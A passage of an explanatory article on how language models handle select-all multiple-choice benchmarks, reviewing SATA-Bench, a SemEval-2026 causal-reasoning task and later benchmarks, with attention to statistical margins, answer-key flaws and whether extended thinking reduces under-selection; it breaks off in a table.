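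This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Models in a comparison usually answer the same questions, so researchers can use a paired test, which looks at the difference on each question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't favor either one. If b is the number that only Model B gets right and a the number that only Model A gets right, the margin for the gap is

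1.96 × √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

Suppose Model B gets 16 more questions right than Model A out of 1,604, a gap of one point.

| Only B right | Only A right | 95% margin for the one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 192 | 2.4 points |
| 58 | 42 | 1.2 points |
| 28 | 12 | 0.8 points |

The gap exceeds its margin only in the last row, where the models disagree on just 40 questions. Real models usually disagree on many more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs and found that the paired standard error is typically about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which roughly matches the first row. So a one-point gap between two different models is normally weak evidence that one is better, even with a paired test, though the margin may be smaller for two settings of the same model.

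Pairing made a visible difference in Bayram's pilot. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, got 42 of 100 questions right with thinking off and 53 with thinking on. The unpaired margin of error for that gap is about 14 points, so the 11-point gain could be chance. But the model got 17 questions right only with thinking and 6 only without it. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time if thinking made no difference. Bayram tested ten models, though, so one such result is not very surprising. With the threshold lowered from 5% to 0.5% to allow for this, none of the ten differences was significant.

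Repeated runs deal with another source of error: a model may answer the same question differently the next time. If researchers run each question K times and average the scores, the variance of the overall score is

(V + W / K) / n

where V is the variance caused by some questions being harder than others, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. More runs shrink only W. In an example by Miller with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs halve the variance, but even infinitely many would remove only two thirds of it.

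Repeated runs help most when combined with pairing, which removes much of the variance from question difficulty. On a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical gap has to reach 11 points to be significant with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both. Unlike averaging scores, taking a majority vote among the answers uses the extra computation to produce a new answer, so it would have to count as part of the treatment.

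These margins can still be too narrow. Questions that share a passage are not independent, and on one reading test Miller's standard error tripled when corrected for this. Prompt wording adds further uncertainty, which more questions don't reduce (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026). Repeating the comparison with several prompts does reduce it. Ariel and colleagues averaged their results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

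### Checking a published comparison

- Do both conditions use the same model? If not, how do the models differ in size, developer and release date?
- What did the prompt ask the control to do, and how many tokens did it actually write?
- What was the token limit, how many replies hit it, and how did the researchers score those?
- How did the software extract the selected set, and did anyone check a sample by hand?
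- Did the researchers choose the questions because reasoning models do well on them?
- Is the gap larger than its paired margin? If the paper gives only the two scores, is it larger than about 1.4 times the margin for one model?
- How many models, prompts and settings did the researchers try, and do they report all of them?

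## What SATA-Bench found across 27 models

SATA-Bench is a set of 1,604 select-all questions, each with 3 to 16 options and at least two correct ones. Xu and colleagues at Amazon published it on May 31, 2025, with results for 27 models. The best-known of these were new at the time, including OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4.1, released on April 14, and its reasoning model o3, released on April 16. Several generations of models have come out since, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. They are still useful for comparing reasoning models with general-purpose ones, because both kinds answered the same questions and the paper reports measures of how many options each model selected.

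### Building the questions

The questions come from six existing datasets. The last column gives the count difference on each, averaged over models.

| Source | Questions | Options | Average number correct | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 328 | 3–15 | 2.8 | −0.68 |
| Toxic language | 255 | 8 | 2.6 | −0.05 |
| Reuters news topics | 248 | 6 | 2.4 | −0.09 |
| Subjects of biomedical articles | 260 | 15 | 5.7 | −1.71 |
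| Subjects of EU laws | 311 | 15 | 5.3 | −1.00 |
| Events in biotech news | 202 | 6 | 2.6 | −0.28 |

The reading-comprehension dataset already had questions with several correct answers. The other five datasets were collections of labeled texts. Xu and colleagues used each text's labels as the correct options and labels it did not have as the wrong ones. In one example, a news item reports that Bangladesh passed on a tender for soft wheat, and the model must choose which topics apply from wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar. The correct answer is wheat and grain, so a model that selects only wheat does not get an exact match.

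Many of the wrong options are easy to reject. For the law questions, the researchers drew the wrong options at random from more than 7,000 concepts used to index EU legislation, and most of those concepts are unrelated to the law in question. This probably helps explain the high precision.

The researchers removed near-duplicates, passages that were very hard to read, and questions with vague words such as "several" or "probably". Five people then judged whether each question was clear. Experienced annotators checked the answer key for the remaining 1,650 questions. At least two reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements.

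During this last check, the annotators also saw four anonymous answers from language models: Claude 3.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 and an OpenAI model that the appendix labels "GPT-4 Turbo (O3)". They were instructed to solve each question before looking at these answers. But an annotator who is unsure about one of fifteen labels may well rely on four answers that agree, which would make the corrected key favor the models that supplied them. At least three of the five large reasoning models in the test belong to the same families as these four models. DeepSeek R1, which does not, scored lowest of the five.

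### How the models answered

Twenty models answered in text. The prompt told them that more than one option was correct and asked them to think step by step, then give the chosen letters in a fixed format. Most of them could write up to 1,024 tokens, but the five reasoning models could write far more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had about 16,000 tokens, and o3 and Grok 3 mini ran at high effort.

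The benchmark therefore compares long, trained reasoning with short, prompted reasoning. It doesn't test these 20 models without reasoning. If a few hundred tokens are enough to go through the options once, the general-purpose models may already have had most of the benefit of reasoning.

In 2.9% of cases, a program found no answer in the required format. Claude 3 Haiku extracted the letters from those replies, and a human check found only four mistakes. Answers lost in extraction probably had little effect on the scores, unless a few models accounted for most of them.

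### Exact match and count bias

These are 11 of the 20 models that answered in text, along with a group of nonexpert humans. The paper's "GPT4" is GPT-4o from November 2024, and its "Grok 3 Think" is Grok 3 mini.

| | Type | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count difference | Count accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
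| Grok 3 mini | reasoning | 39.7% | 83.9% | 86.3% | +0.06 | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 39.5% | 85.9% | 83.2% | −0.20 | 46.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | reasoning | 37.9% | 85.0% | 78.8% | −0.32 | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | general-purpose | 37.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% | −0.43 | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | general-purpose | 36.5% | 84.6% | 78.8% | −0.35 | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 36.5% | 84.6% | 83.3% | −0.01 | 43.8% |
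| Claude 3.5 Haiku | general-purpose | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | +0.18 | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general-purpose | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Nonexpert humans | | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

o3 had the highest exact match, but its lead over GPT-4.1 is only 1.3 points. For two different models on a test of this size, the margin of error is typically about 2.4 points even with a paired test. GPT-4.1 also did better on the Jaccard index, with 75.2% to o3's 73.9%. o3 was more careful about what it selected and left out more correct options.

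Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from February 2024, selected the right number of options most often, on 48.0% of questions. But when o3 selected the right number, it had the right options about 91% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude 3 Sonnet (exact match divided by count accuracy). So o3's advantage over the older model was in choosing between options.

Those ratios are approximate because the two columns don't seem to cover the same questions. Every count accuracy for the 20 models matches a whole number of questions out of 1,650, but most don't match a whole number out of 1,604. Xu and colleagues apparently calculated count accuracy before dropping the last questions.

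DeepSeek R1 came 16th of the 20 models overall, but it had the highest exact match on the biomedical questions, which have the largest number of correct options. GPT-4.1 was best at reading comprehension, o3 at both kinds of news, and Claude 3.7 at toxic language and law. A different mix of questions could easily have changed the ranking.

The count bias is more consistent. On average, 25 of the 27 models selected too few options, and the exceptions were Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In an extreme case, about 90% of the options Llama 3.1 70B selected were correct, but it missed so many other correct options that it got fewer than one set in five exactly right. No model got above 20% exact match on questions with more than seven correct options.

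The size of the bias also depended on the source. On the biomedical questions, models selected an average of 1.71 options too few, a shortfall equal to 30% of the number of correct options. On the news topics, they selected 0.09 too few. The average for toxic language was even closer to zero, but the average absolute difference was 1.28 options, so models often selected the wrong number, and selecting too many on some questions offset selecting too few on others.

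### Claude 3.7 with thinking on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model tested with thinking both on and off, so it provides the best evidence here about the effect of thinking. Its exact match rate was 37.8% with thinking off and 37.9% with it on, a difference of about two questions.

The model selected slightly more options when it deliberated. Its count difference moved from −0.43 to −0.32, or about one extra option for every nine questions, and count accuracy rose from 43.6% to 44.5%. Recall rose by 1.6 points and precision fell by 0.3, so the extra options seem to have included both correct and wrong ones.

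One pair is limited evidence. The sampling error is consistent with a real effect of a point or two in either direction, and the version with thinking off also reasoned step by step in its reply. But the bigger thinking budget is unlikely to improve exact match by much, at least for this model on these questions.

With thinking on, Claude 3.7 did much worse on one metric, RStd, which rose from 6.6 to 18.8. RStd measures how much a model's recall depends on the letter in front of an option. It is the standard deviation of the recall for A, the recall for B, and so on, so a model that finds correct options equally well under every letter has an RStd of 0. DeepSeek R1 had an RStd of 17.4, and none of the other models that answered in text had more than 11.1.

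This could mean that deliberation made the model more sensitive to an option's position in the list, but RStd is hard to interpret. It gives every letter the same weight, even though letters such as N and O appear only on the longest questions. A model with 80% recall on fourteen letters and 5% on the fifteenth would have an RStd of 18.7, almost entirely because of that one letter. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), RStd also combines how often answers change when the options are reordered with how unevenly those changes are spread across the letters, so a rise in the score could come from either.

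Selection probability divergence, another measure in the same table, fell slightly for Claude 3.7 with thinking on, from 0.49 to 0.46. It compares how often a model selects each letter with how often that letter is correct, and it grows quickly if a model avoids a letter. A severe new bias against one letter would probably have raised it, so the jump in RStd is weak evidence that thinking did any harm.

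The paper's direct test of option order is also inconclusive. Xu and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order for the main results, then shuffled them for a few models, not including Claude 3.7. Precision fell by 3.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and by 34.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Since the researchers had already shuffled the options when they built the questions, a second shuffle shouldn't make the questions harder on average. Haiku's drop may come from a fault in the scoring.

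### Averages for the two groups

Xu and colleagues don't report averages for reasoning or general-purpose models, so the averages below are calculated from their results for the 20 models that answered in text, with each model weighted equally. The reasoning models are the five that had a thinking budget.

| Group | Models | Exact match | Count difference | Count accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5 | 36.8% | −0.25 | 42.4% |
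| General-purpose | 15 | 31.5% | −0.50 | 38.0% |
| General-purpose, without the four weakest | 11 | 35.6% | −0.28 | 42.8% |
| Reasoning, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 3 | 38.7% | −0.24 | 44.8% |
| General-purpose, from the same companies | 10 | 36.2% | −0.27 | 43.5% |

The reasoning models scored 5.3 points higher on exact match and had half the count bias, mostly because of four general-purpose models: Mistral Large 2, Qwen Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 70B. These four scored between 17.9% and 22.8% on exact match, and each selected more than one option too few on average. Without them, the gap in exact match shrinks to 1.2 points, the gap in count difference almost disappears, and the general-purpose models are slightly ahead on count accuracy.

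Removing weak models from only one group is unfair to the other, so the last two rows keep only the three companies that have models in both groups. The reasoning models then lead by 2.5 points on exact match, and the count difference is nearly the same for both groups. This comparison still favors the reasoning models somewhat, because the ten general-purpose models include older ones and small, cheap ones such as GPT-4.1 mini. Age and size could account for the entire 2.5-point gap, and the results give no sign that reasoning models as a group were better at judging how many options to select.

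### Two small reasoning models that did not reason

The other seven models were small, and more than 5% of their replies lacked an answer that a program could read. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the step-by-step instruction and measured the probability that each option letter would be the first token of the reply. They selected every option whose probability was above a cutoff, which they tuned for each model on 100 questions.

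Two of these seven are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, got 8.9% exact match, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning got 2.1%. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B got 13.8%. From these scores alone, it might seem that training to reason made small models worse at select-all questions.

But the researchers took both reasoning models' answers before either had written anything. The first token of such a model's reply normally begins its reasoning, so the probabilities of A, B and C at that point have little to do with the answer it would eventually give, which means these two scores aren't evidence for or against reasoning.

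First-token probabilities are a poor basis for selecting a set of answers in other models too. Ma and colleagues studied how Llama 3 models assign multiple labels to a text and concluded that these probabilities do not reflect the model's confidence in each label. In 48% to 69% of cases when the models labeled emotions in tweets, the label ranked second at the first step was not the next one they named. A cutoff on first-token probabilities will therefore miss many labels the model would go on to give.

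The same small models scored very differently when their answers were obtained in other ways. When Xu and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the general-purpose Phi-3 rose from 3.0% exact match to 25.5%. The small R1 model fell from 8.9% to 0.1% because it accepted far too many options, which raised its recall from 46% to 90% but lowered its precision from 72% to 40%. With Choice Funnel, a method from the same paper that selects one option at a time, Phi-4-mini-reasoning rose from 2.1% exact match to 18.4%.

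### What happens when the model knows the number

Xu and colleagues also changed the task in several ways to find out why models fail. These results are averages over three models.

| Version of the task | Exact match | Count difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 33.0% | −0.25 |
| Prompt gives the correct number for each question | 54.0% | −0.08 |
| Separate single-answer questions | 45.5% | n/a |
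| Prompt gives the average number for the whole test | 27.3% | −0.40 |
| Five worked examples | 28.4% | −0.42 |
| Instruction to evaluate each option individually | 30.5% | −0.64 |

Telling the three models the number of correct options raised exact match by 20.95 percentage points. SATA-Bench concludes that models fail primarily because they struggle to determine how many options are correct, but its results support a weaker claim. The models failed on 67% of questions with the standard prompt and still failed on 46% when they were told the number, so not knowing it accounts for about a third of the failures. Even that share may be too high, because the number is sometimes a strong hint about which options are correct. A model told that five of six options are correct only has to find the incorrect one.

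The single-answer version tests whether models can tell correct options from wrong ones when they don't have to decide how many to select. A question with three correct options and six wrong ones becomes three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six wrong ones. The model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. The score on this version was 45.5%, 12.53 points higher than on the original. So on more than half of the original questions, the models chose a wrong option over a correct one at least once, and learning to select the right number of options would not fix those errors.

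The last row matters most for reasoning models, because deliberation on a select-all question should roughly amount to checking the options one by one. Exact match fell from 33.0% to 30.5%, and the models selected even fewer options. But the prompt said there were "four candidate answers" and told the model to "choose the best answer", although every question had at least two correct options and many had fifteen options in total. A model that took this literally would select too few. The prompt with five worked examples used the same wording. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether checking each option helps.

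### Why models select too few options

Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few answers because developers mostly train and test them on questions with one correct answer. They did not test this. Doing so would require training similar models with and without multi-answer questions.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Ma and colleagues inferred that Llama 3 models were trained mostly on single-label formats, because the models gave several labels only about as often as the examples in the prompt did. Further fine-tuning strengthened their focus on one label at a time. *Koa-decision* (2026) describes a way to make language models classify text in a single step. Its method is meant to avoid the problem by training the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply.

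On the other hand, single-answer training should hurt reasoning models most, because they practice so much at reaching one checkable result. The evidence is mixed, since o3 left out more options than GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini had almost no count bias on average. A general habit of stopping early should also appear on the news questions, but the models selected nearly the right number of options there.

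The nonexpert humans in the table also selected too few options, by 0.6 on average, even though the instructions said that every question had at least two correct answers. They were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and some were probably in a hurry. Still, their results suggest that something about these questions may lead both people and models to stop selecting too early.

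The models left out more correct options on questions that had more of them, but this adds little evidence of a bias against long answers. Anyone unsure how many options were correct would tend to do the same. For example, someone who selected four options on every question would select six too few when ten were correct and two too many when two were correct. The models also selected too few options on average across all questions, which still needs an explanation.

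The answer key may also be at fault. For the toxic-language questions, the labels came from the Perspective API, an automatic scorer. Each sentence had two scores per category, one for each half, and Xu and colleagues counted a category as correct if the two added up to more than 1.5. A higher cutoff would have made fewer categories correct, so whether a model selected "too few" depends partly on an arbitrary cutoff.

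The reading-comprehension questions have a different problem, which is that a sensible selection may not match the answer key. Hugging Face's *sata bench raw*, the pool of 7,983 questions from before the human checks, includes a question about who created the eastern transept of a church. Its key marks both "Hugh of Avalon" and "Hugh of Avalon created the eastern transept" as correct, so a model that selects only one has answered the question but still under-selects. For a question about who handled many pro bono cases, the key lists "Roy Barnes", "Gov. Roy Barnes" and "Congress". A model that sensibly leaves out Congress would not get an exact match.

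The annotators may have corrected or removed these questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some labels could still be wrong. But any remaining duplicate answers would help explain why models selected 0.68 options too few on reading comprehension, where the average question has only 2.8 correct options. To check this directly, researchers could collect the questions on which strong models from different companies all leave out the same option, and have people who haven't seen the key decide whether that option belongs in it.

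## Turning thinking on and off, and newer multi-answer tests

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model that SATA-Bench tested with thinking both on and off. A 2026 competition on the causes of news events adds three more on/off pairs, all of them models from 2025, and a detailed account of the errors that 14 models made. Three benchmarks from late 2026 test newer models on questions with several answers, but none compares thinking on with thinking off.

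### Choosing the causes of a news event

SemEval is a yearly series of shared tests for language-processing systems. Cao and colleagues organized its Task 12 for 2026, which gives a system an event, a collection of news articles and four options. The system has to select every option that directly caused the event. In an example given by Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, the event is the Chinese government's criticism of Japan's plan to release treated wastewater from Fukushima. The options are:

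- A: The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that the effect would be negligible.
- B: Japan's cabinet approved a plan for the water in 2021.
- C: Japan announced its plan to release the water.
- D: The plant's operator has used water to cool the fuel rods since 2011.

The correct answers are B and C. Option D is background, and the task counts only direct causes. Cao and colleagues give the example of a flood, for which heavy rain is a direct cause and global warming is background.

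The 2,831 questions cover 60 news topics from 2016 to 2025. Each topic comes with about 20 articles, or 28,000 tokens, and the organizers deliberately included some irrelevant ones. A system has to find the evidence before judging the options, so the reading is harder than in most of SATA-Bench.

The competition used the partial-credit rule from the section on scoring, under which a correct but incomplete set earns half a point. This rule is generous to systems that select too few options. Of the 400 development questions, which teams used to build and check their systems, 190 have more than one correct option. A system that always selected one correct option would score (210 + 95) / 400 ≈ 0.76 without getting any multi-answer question fully right.

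### Three models with thinking on and off

Karafyllis and colleagues, whose system won the competition, first ran 15 models on the development questions without any of the system's later corrections. They ran three of the models with thinking both on and off.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.781 | 0.794 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.790 | 0.828 | +0.038 |
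| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.709 | 0.774 | +0.065 |

All three scores rose with extended thinking, and Karafyllis and colleagues conclude that it consistently helps. But if thinking made no difference, all three scores would still move in the same direction one time in four.

They also report that no difference between any two of their models was statistically significant. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the scores range from 0.611 for Qwen3-32B to 0.828 for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, a gap of about 22 points. Even without a paired test, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores on 400 independent questions is at most about 6 points. The two Claude gains are well within that margin, and the DeepSeek gain of 6.5 points is just outside it. But the questions are not independent, since many share articles and some are about the same event, so the true margin is wider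 and the DeepSeek result is best treated as borderline.

The prompt told every model to write one or two sentences about each option before answering, whether or not thinking was on, so the control group also reasoned. The gains therefore show what long deliberation adds to a short analysis of the options. A model that answered immediately might have scored lower.

Partial credit makes the gains harder to interpret. With thinking on, Sonnet 4.5 gained 15 points in total over the 400 questions. Thinking might have turned 15 answers that scored zero into exact matches, or completed 30 sets that were half right. It might also have removed a wrong option from 30 sets that stayed incomplete, which would not have improved exact match. Karafyllis and colleagues report exact match for Sonnet 4.5 only with thinking on, so their results don't show which of these happened.

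These pairs are a better test of the effect of thinking than comparisons between different models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.801 with thinking off, higher than Sonnet 4 with thinking on. DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, scored 0.718, barely above DeepSeek V3.1 without thinking.

Other teams got mixed results from prompted reasoning. Cao and colleagues report that some found that asking for step-by-step or multi-stage reasoning lowered their scores because it strengthened false lines of argument.

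### Missing causes

Exact match is available for three of the strongest models, all with thinking on.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer questions, exact match | 91.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Multi-answer questions, exact match | 52.6% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Multi-answer questions, correct but incomplete | 34.7% | 31.6% | 22.6% |
| Multi-answer questions, no credit | 12.6% | 7.9% | 13.7% |

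The last two rows follow from the exact-match rates and the overall scores, assuming that both come from the same runs.

GPT-5.2, run at its highest effort setting, was the best of the three models when one option was correct and the worst when several were. In most of its failures on multi-answer questions, it selected only correct options but missed some, so the high effort setting did not stop it from selecting too few.

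Karafyllis and colleagues found the same bias across 14 models, counting 1,389 under-selections and only 52 over-selections in 5,600 answers. Leaving aside empty answers, a model can select too few options only on the 190 multi-answer questions, and the models did so about half the time on those. Over-selection was possible on far more questions but happened less than 1% of the time. These totals combine models with thinking on and off, so they don't show whether thinking reduces the bias.

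On 42 questions, no model selected the exact set of correct options. The models selected an average of 1.2 options on these questions, where an average of 2.4 were correct, and on 83% of them the most common answer was a single option. This group includes only questions that every model got wrong, so the shortfall was smaller on the rest of the test.

Karafyllis and colleagues sorted 38 of the 42 questions into three patterns. In the most common, which covers 18 questions, models name one link in a chain of causes and leave out the others. For one question about South Korea's martial law crisis, the chain runs from the declaration of martial law, through soldiers storming parliament and the annulment of the decree, to the president's impeachment. Three options were correct, and all 14 models selected the same one.

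In another 11 questions, models preferred the cause closest to the event. On several questions about Brexit, they selected the vote to leave the European Union but missed the holding of the referendum. In the remaining nine, a dramatic cause overshadowed a less striking one. Asked why Lebanon's prime minister resigned after the Beirut explosion, all 14 models selected the explosion that killed 200 people, and none selected the destruction of medical infrastructure.

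### Problems with the prompt and the answer key

The prompt encouraged all three patterns, so they may not be flaws in how models reason about causes. Models were instructed to choose all options that apply, but to select several only if each was "individually sufficient" to cause the event. They were also instructed to use single-step reasoning and avoid multi-step causal chains. A model that followed these instructions should leave out most links in a chain. It should also leave out the Brexit referendum, since holding a vote doesn't by itself produce a vote to leave. Damage to hospitals alone probably would not have brought down Lebanon's government either.

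After studying the errors, Karafyllis and colleagues wrote a second prompt that instructs the model to check whether the event could have happened without each cause, and to reconsider the remaining options once it has found the strongest. Comparing the two prompts' scores would be a good test of how much the first one contributed, but they don't report a score for the second.

The scoring rule is a less likely explanation. Under partial credit, it can be sensible to leave out an option with less than a 2/3 chance of being correct, and Cao and colleagues note that many teams made their systems cautious for this reason. But the first prompt did not mention this rule, so the models had no reason to adjust to it.

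The answer key is uncertain too. Three annotators rated the causal relation between each possible cause and the event as absent, moderate or strong. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The organizers dropped a pair of events only when all three annotators gave different ratings, so an option could be included in the key or left out even if one annotator disagreed. Models tend to miss secondary causes, which are probably the ones people disagree about most.

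Some of the answer keys are odd. For the event "Facebook changed its corporate name to Meta at the annual Connect event", one of the three causes marked correct is that Mark Zuckerberg introduced Meta at Connect 2021. This nearly restates the event, so a careful reader could easily reject it as a cause.

In addition, 22.9% of the questions contain the same option twice under different letters. The prompt told models to select both copies if the option was correct. But a model that selects only one has identified the cause and still counts as under-selecting, as with the duplicate answers in SATA-Bench's source data. (The team fixed many such errors afterwards with consistency rules.)

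The paper also gives two figures for the share of development questions with several correct answers, 43.6% and 47.5%. The correct figure is 47.5%, or 190 of the 400 questions. Only that split makes all six exact-match rates in the table above correspond to whole numbers of questions. The 43.6% figure is the share for the training and development questions combined.

On the final test, only 18.3% of the questions had several correct answers, and Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 0.904 before any corrections, up from 0.828. If it had done as well on each type of question as before, the new mix would still have raised its score to 0.863. So about half of the improvement came from having fewer multi-answer questions.

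The models probably do tend to select too few causes, since 1,389 to 52 is very lopsided and SATA-Bench found the same tendency with different prompts and sources. But this test can't show how strong the tendency is. The comparison of thinking on and off is safer, because both settings used the same prompt and key. Still, a model that thinks for longer might apply the strict instructions more literally, which would hide some of the benefit of thinking.

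### Stopping early and overthinking

Deliberation could increase or decrease the number of options a model selects. *SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one error that longer thinking should prevent and another that it may cause. Its benchmark consists of logic puzzles about everyday knowledge, which a program generated from a hand-built database of facts and rules. Each puzzle has one or more correct options. Unlike in the SemEval test, the prompt stated that only an exact match would count.

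In one puzzle, four numbered photos show a mango, apple juice, a bayberry and a carrot, and the question is which photos show a fruit. The clues are:

- The item on photo 2 is a fruit and tastes sour.
- The item on photo 4 is neither a fruit nor a vegetable.
- The item on photo 3 reflects light of a longer wavelength than the item on photo 1.

A model can tell from the first clue that photo 2 shows a fruit. To find the other fruit, it has to match the apple juice to photo 4 and the bayberry to photo 2, then use color to match the orange carrot to photo 3 and the yellow mango to photo 1. The correct set is photos 1 and 2, so a model that stops after finding the first fruit selects too few.

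Zhan and colleagues found that models sometimes do stop early, answering once they have one correct option even though the prompt allows several. They suggest that the training data contains too many single-answer questions, the same untested explanation that SATA-Bench gave. A model that works through every option should make this mistake less often.

The opposite error is to think of an unusual case that makes a wrong option fit. In a puzzle that asked for an item with white flowers, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned that a birdcage could qualify because someone might decorate it with them. Zhan and colleagues saw this kind of overthinking in OpenAI's o1 models and in DeepSeek R1. The more a model deliberates, the more chances it has to find such a case, which on a select-all question would lead it to select an extra option.

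If longer thinking makes the first error rarer and the second more common, the average number of selected options would rise while exact match might hardly change. Claude 3.7's results on SATA-Bench fit this pattern: with thinking, it added both correct and wrong options, and its exact match did not change. This explanation is only a guess, because Zhan and colleagues identified both errors by reading individual replies and did not count how often either occurred.

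The overall scores show that deliberation helped on these puzzles despite any overthinking. DeepSeek R1 got 64.7% right and DeepSeek-V3 got 50.6%, although DeepSeek built both from the same base model. Unreadable answers, which made up 3.9% of V3's replies and 0.6% of R1's, can explain at most about 3 points of the 14-point gap. But the puzzles require up to 11 steps of inference, so R1 may have been better at working out the facts. The scores also combine questions that have one correct option with questions that have several, and they don't directly measure whether the models stopped at the right point. Not every reasoning model did well, as o3-mini scored 42.4%, slightly less than the general-purpose GPT-4o at 44.8%.

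On AbductionBench, a newer benchmark, Salimi and colleagues compared models' accuracy with the number of steps in their written reasoning. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna got 78.5% right when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Harder questions probably led to longer reasoning, so the lower accuracy need not be due to overthinking.

### Three benchmarks from late 2026

AbductionBench collects tasks on finding explanations, including questions from the SemEval competition. TCMQA, the September test of traditional Chinese medicine, covers 29 small and mid-sized open models. MMDM, by Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026), tests 28 decision models, which return only probabilities.

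| Benchmark | Result for | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Options selected | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCMQA | best model | 79.5% | 55.0% | 3.40, with 3.50 correct | at most 16 tokens |
| MMDM | best model | 76.0% | 36.8% | n/a (scored by ranking) | none |
| AbductionBench | average of eight models | n/a | 10.6 points lower | n/a | prompt varied, thinking mode not |

The three losses are not comparable with each other. TCMQA and MMDM use different questions for the two formats, and the formats differ in difficulty even for someone who is guessing. A random letter is right on 20% of TCMQA's single-answer questions. A random set of at least two of the five options is right on about 4% of its multi-answer questions, because there are 26 such sets.

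In TCMQA, Huang and colleagues found that all 29 models did worse on the multi-answer questions. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 24.5 points lower on them, but this doesn't necessarily mean it knew much less about them. If its errors on different options were independent, it would need to judge only about 89% of the options correctly to get 55% of the answer sets exactly right.

This model selected 3.40 options on average, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it picks sets that are about the right size but slightly wrong. They may be right, but a model that selects too many options on some questions and too few on others could also average 3.40. Among weaker models, Gemma-3-12B selected too many on average (3.82) and got 18.1% of the sets right. Gemma-3-270M selected too few (0.90), as if every question had a single answer, and got none right.

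TCMQA has a 16-token limit, so it tests models without deliberation. Their errors include selecting too many options as well as too few. The test can't show whether thinking would correct either error.

MMDM's models don't deliberate either, and its scoring is more lenient than exact match. A model gets a multi-answer question right if it gives every correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so it doesn't have to select the right number of options. Even so, the best model, WeMM-JEV 27B, scored only 36.8%, compared with 3.3% for random probabilities.

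The same model got 76.0% on the single-answer questions, but much of that gap comes from the subject matter. MMDM's multi-answer questions are concentrated in four areas: choosing tools, planning under constraints, ordering workflow steps, and judging options that refer to each other. On single-answer questions in the last three areas, WeMM-JEV scored only 47% to 58%.

One multi-answer question, about eight reports that make claims about each other, shows why a model might need to deliberate. For example, the Hazel report says that the Maple report is false, and the Maple report says that the Pine or Willow report is true. The only consistent solution is that Hazel is false and the other seven are true. Shen and colleagues show three models' answers, and each model gave Hazel a higher probability than at least one true report. A person would solve this by trying out assumptions and following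 their consequences, which is hard to do without intermediate steps. The question would be good for comparing thinking on and off, but decision models have no such setting.

AbductionBench comes closest to isolating the effect of the format. For several tasks, Salimi and colleagues tested one version that required a single answer and another that allowed more than one. All eight models did worse on the version that allowed more than one. Scores fell by about 4 points for Qwen-3.5-27B, 9 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 28 for the very small Qwen-3.5-2B.

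On at least one of these tasks, the whole loss comes from selecting too many options. The task, mentioned earlier, is to choose between two explanations, only one of which is correct. When the models could choose both, their average exact match fell from 84.5% to 75.0%, and their average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 82.8%. Selecting both explanations is the only answer that earns partial F1, and it scores 2/3, so the 7.8-point gap between F1 and exact match means that the models selected both about 12% of the time. They chose only the wrong explanation, or gave no usable answer, on about 13% of the questions, which is below the 15.5% error rate in the single-answer version.

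This is the reverse of the SemEval result. When only one option is correct, a model that selects at least one can't select too few, but it can select too many if the test allows more than one answer. A model's tendency to select too many or too few options therefore depends heavily on the questions. The same model could look too generous on a test with mostly single-answer questions and too cautious on one with many correct options.

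AbductionBench also offers a partial update on deliberation. Salimi and colleagues gave models from 2026 a sample of 50 SemEval questions, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, drawing three replies per question each time. These are the F1 scores of the four larger models:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
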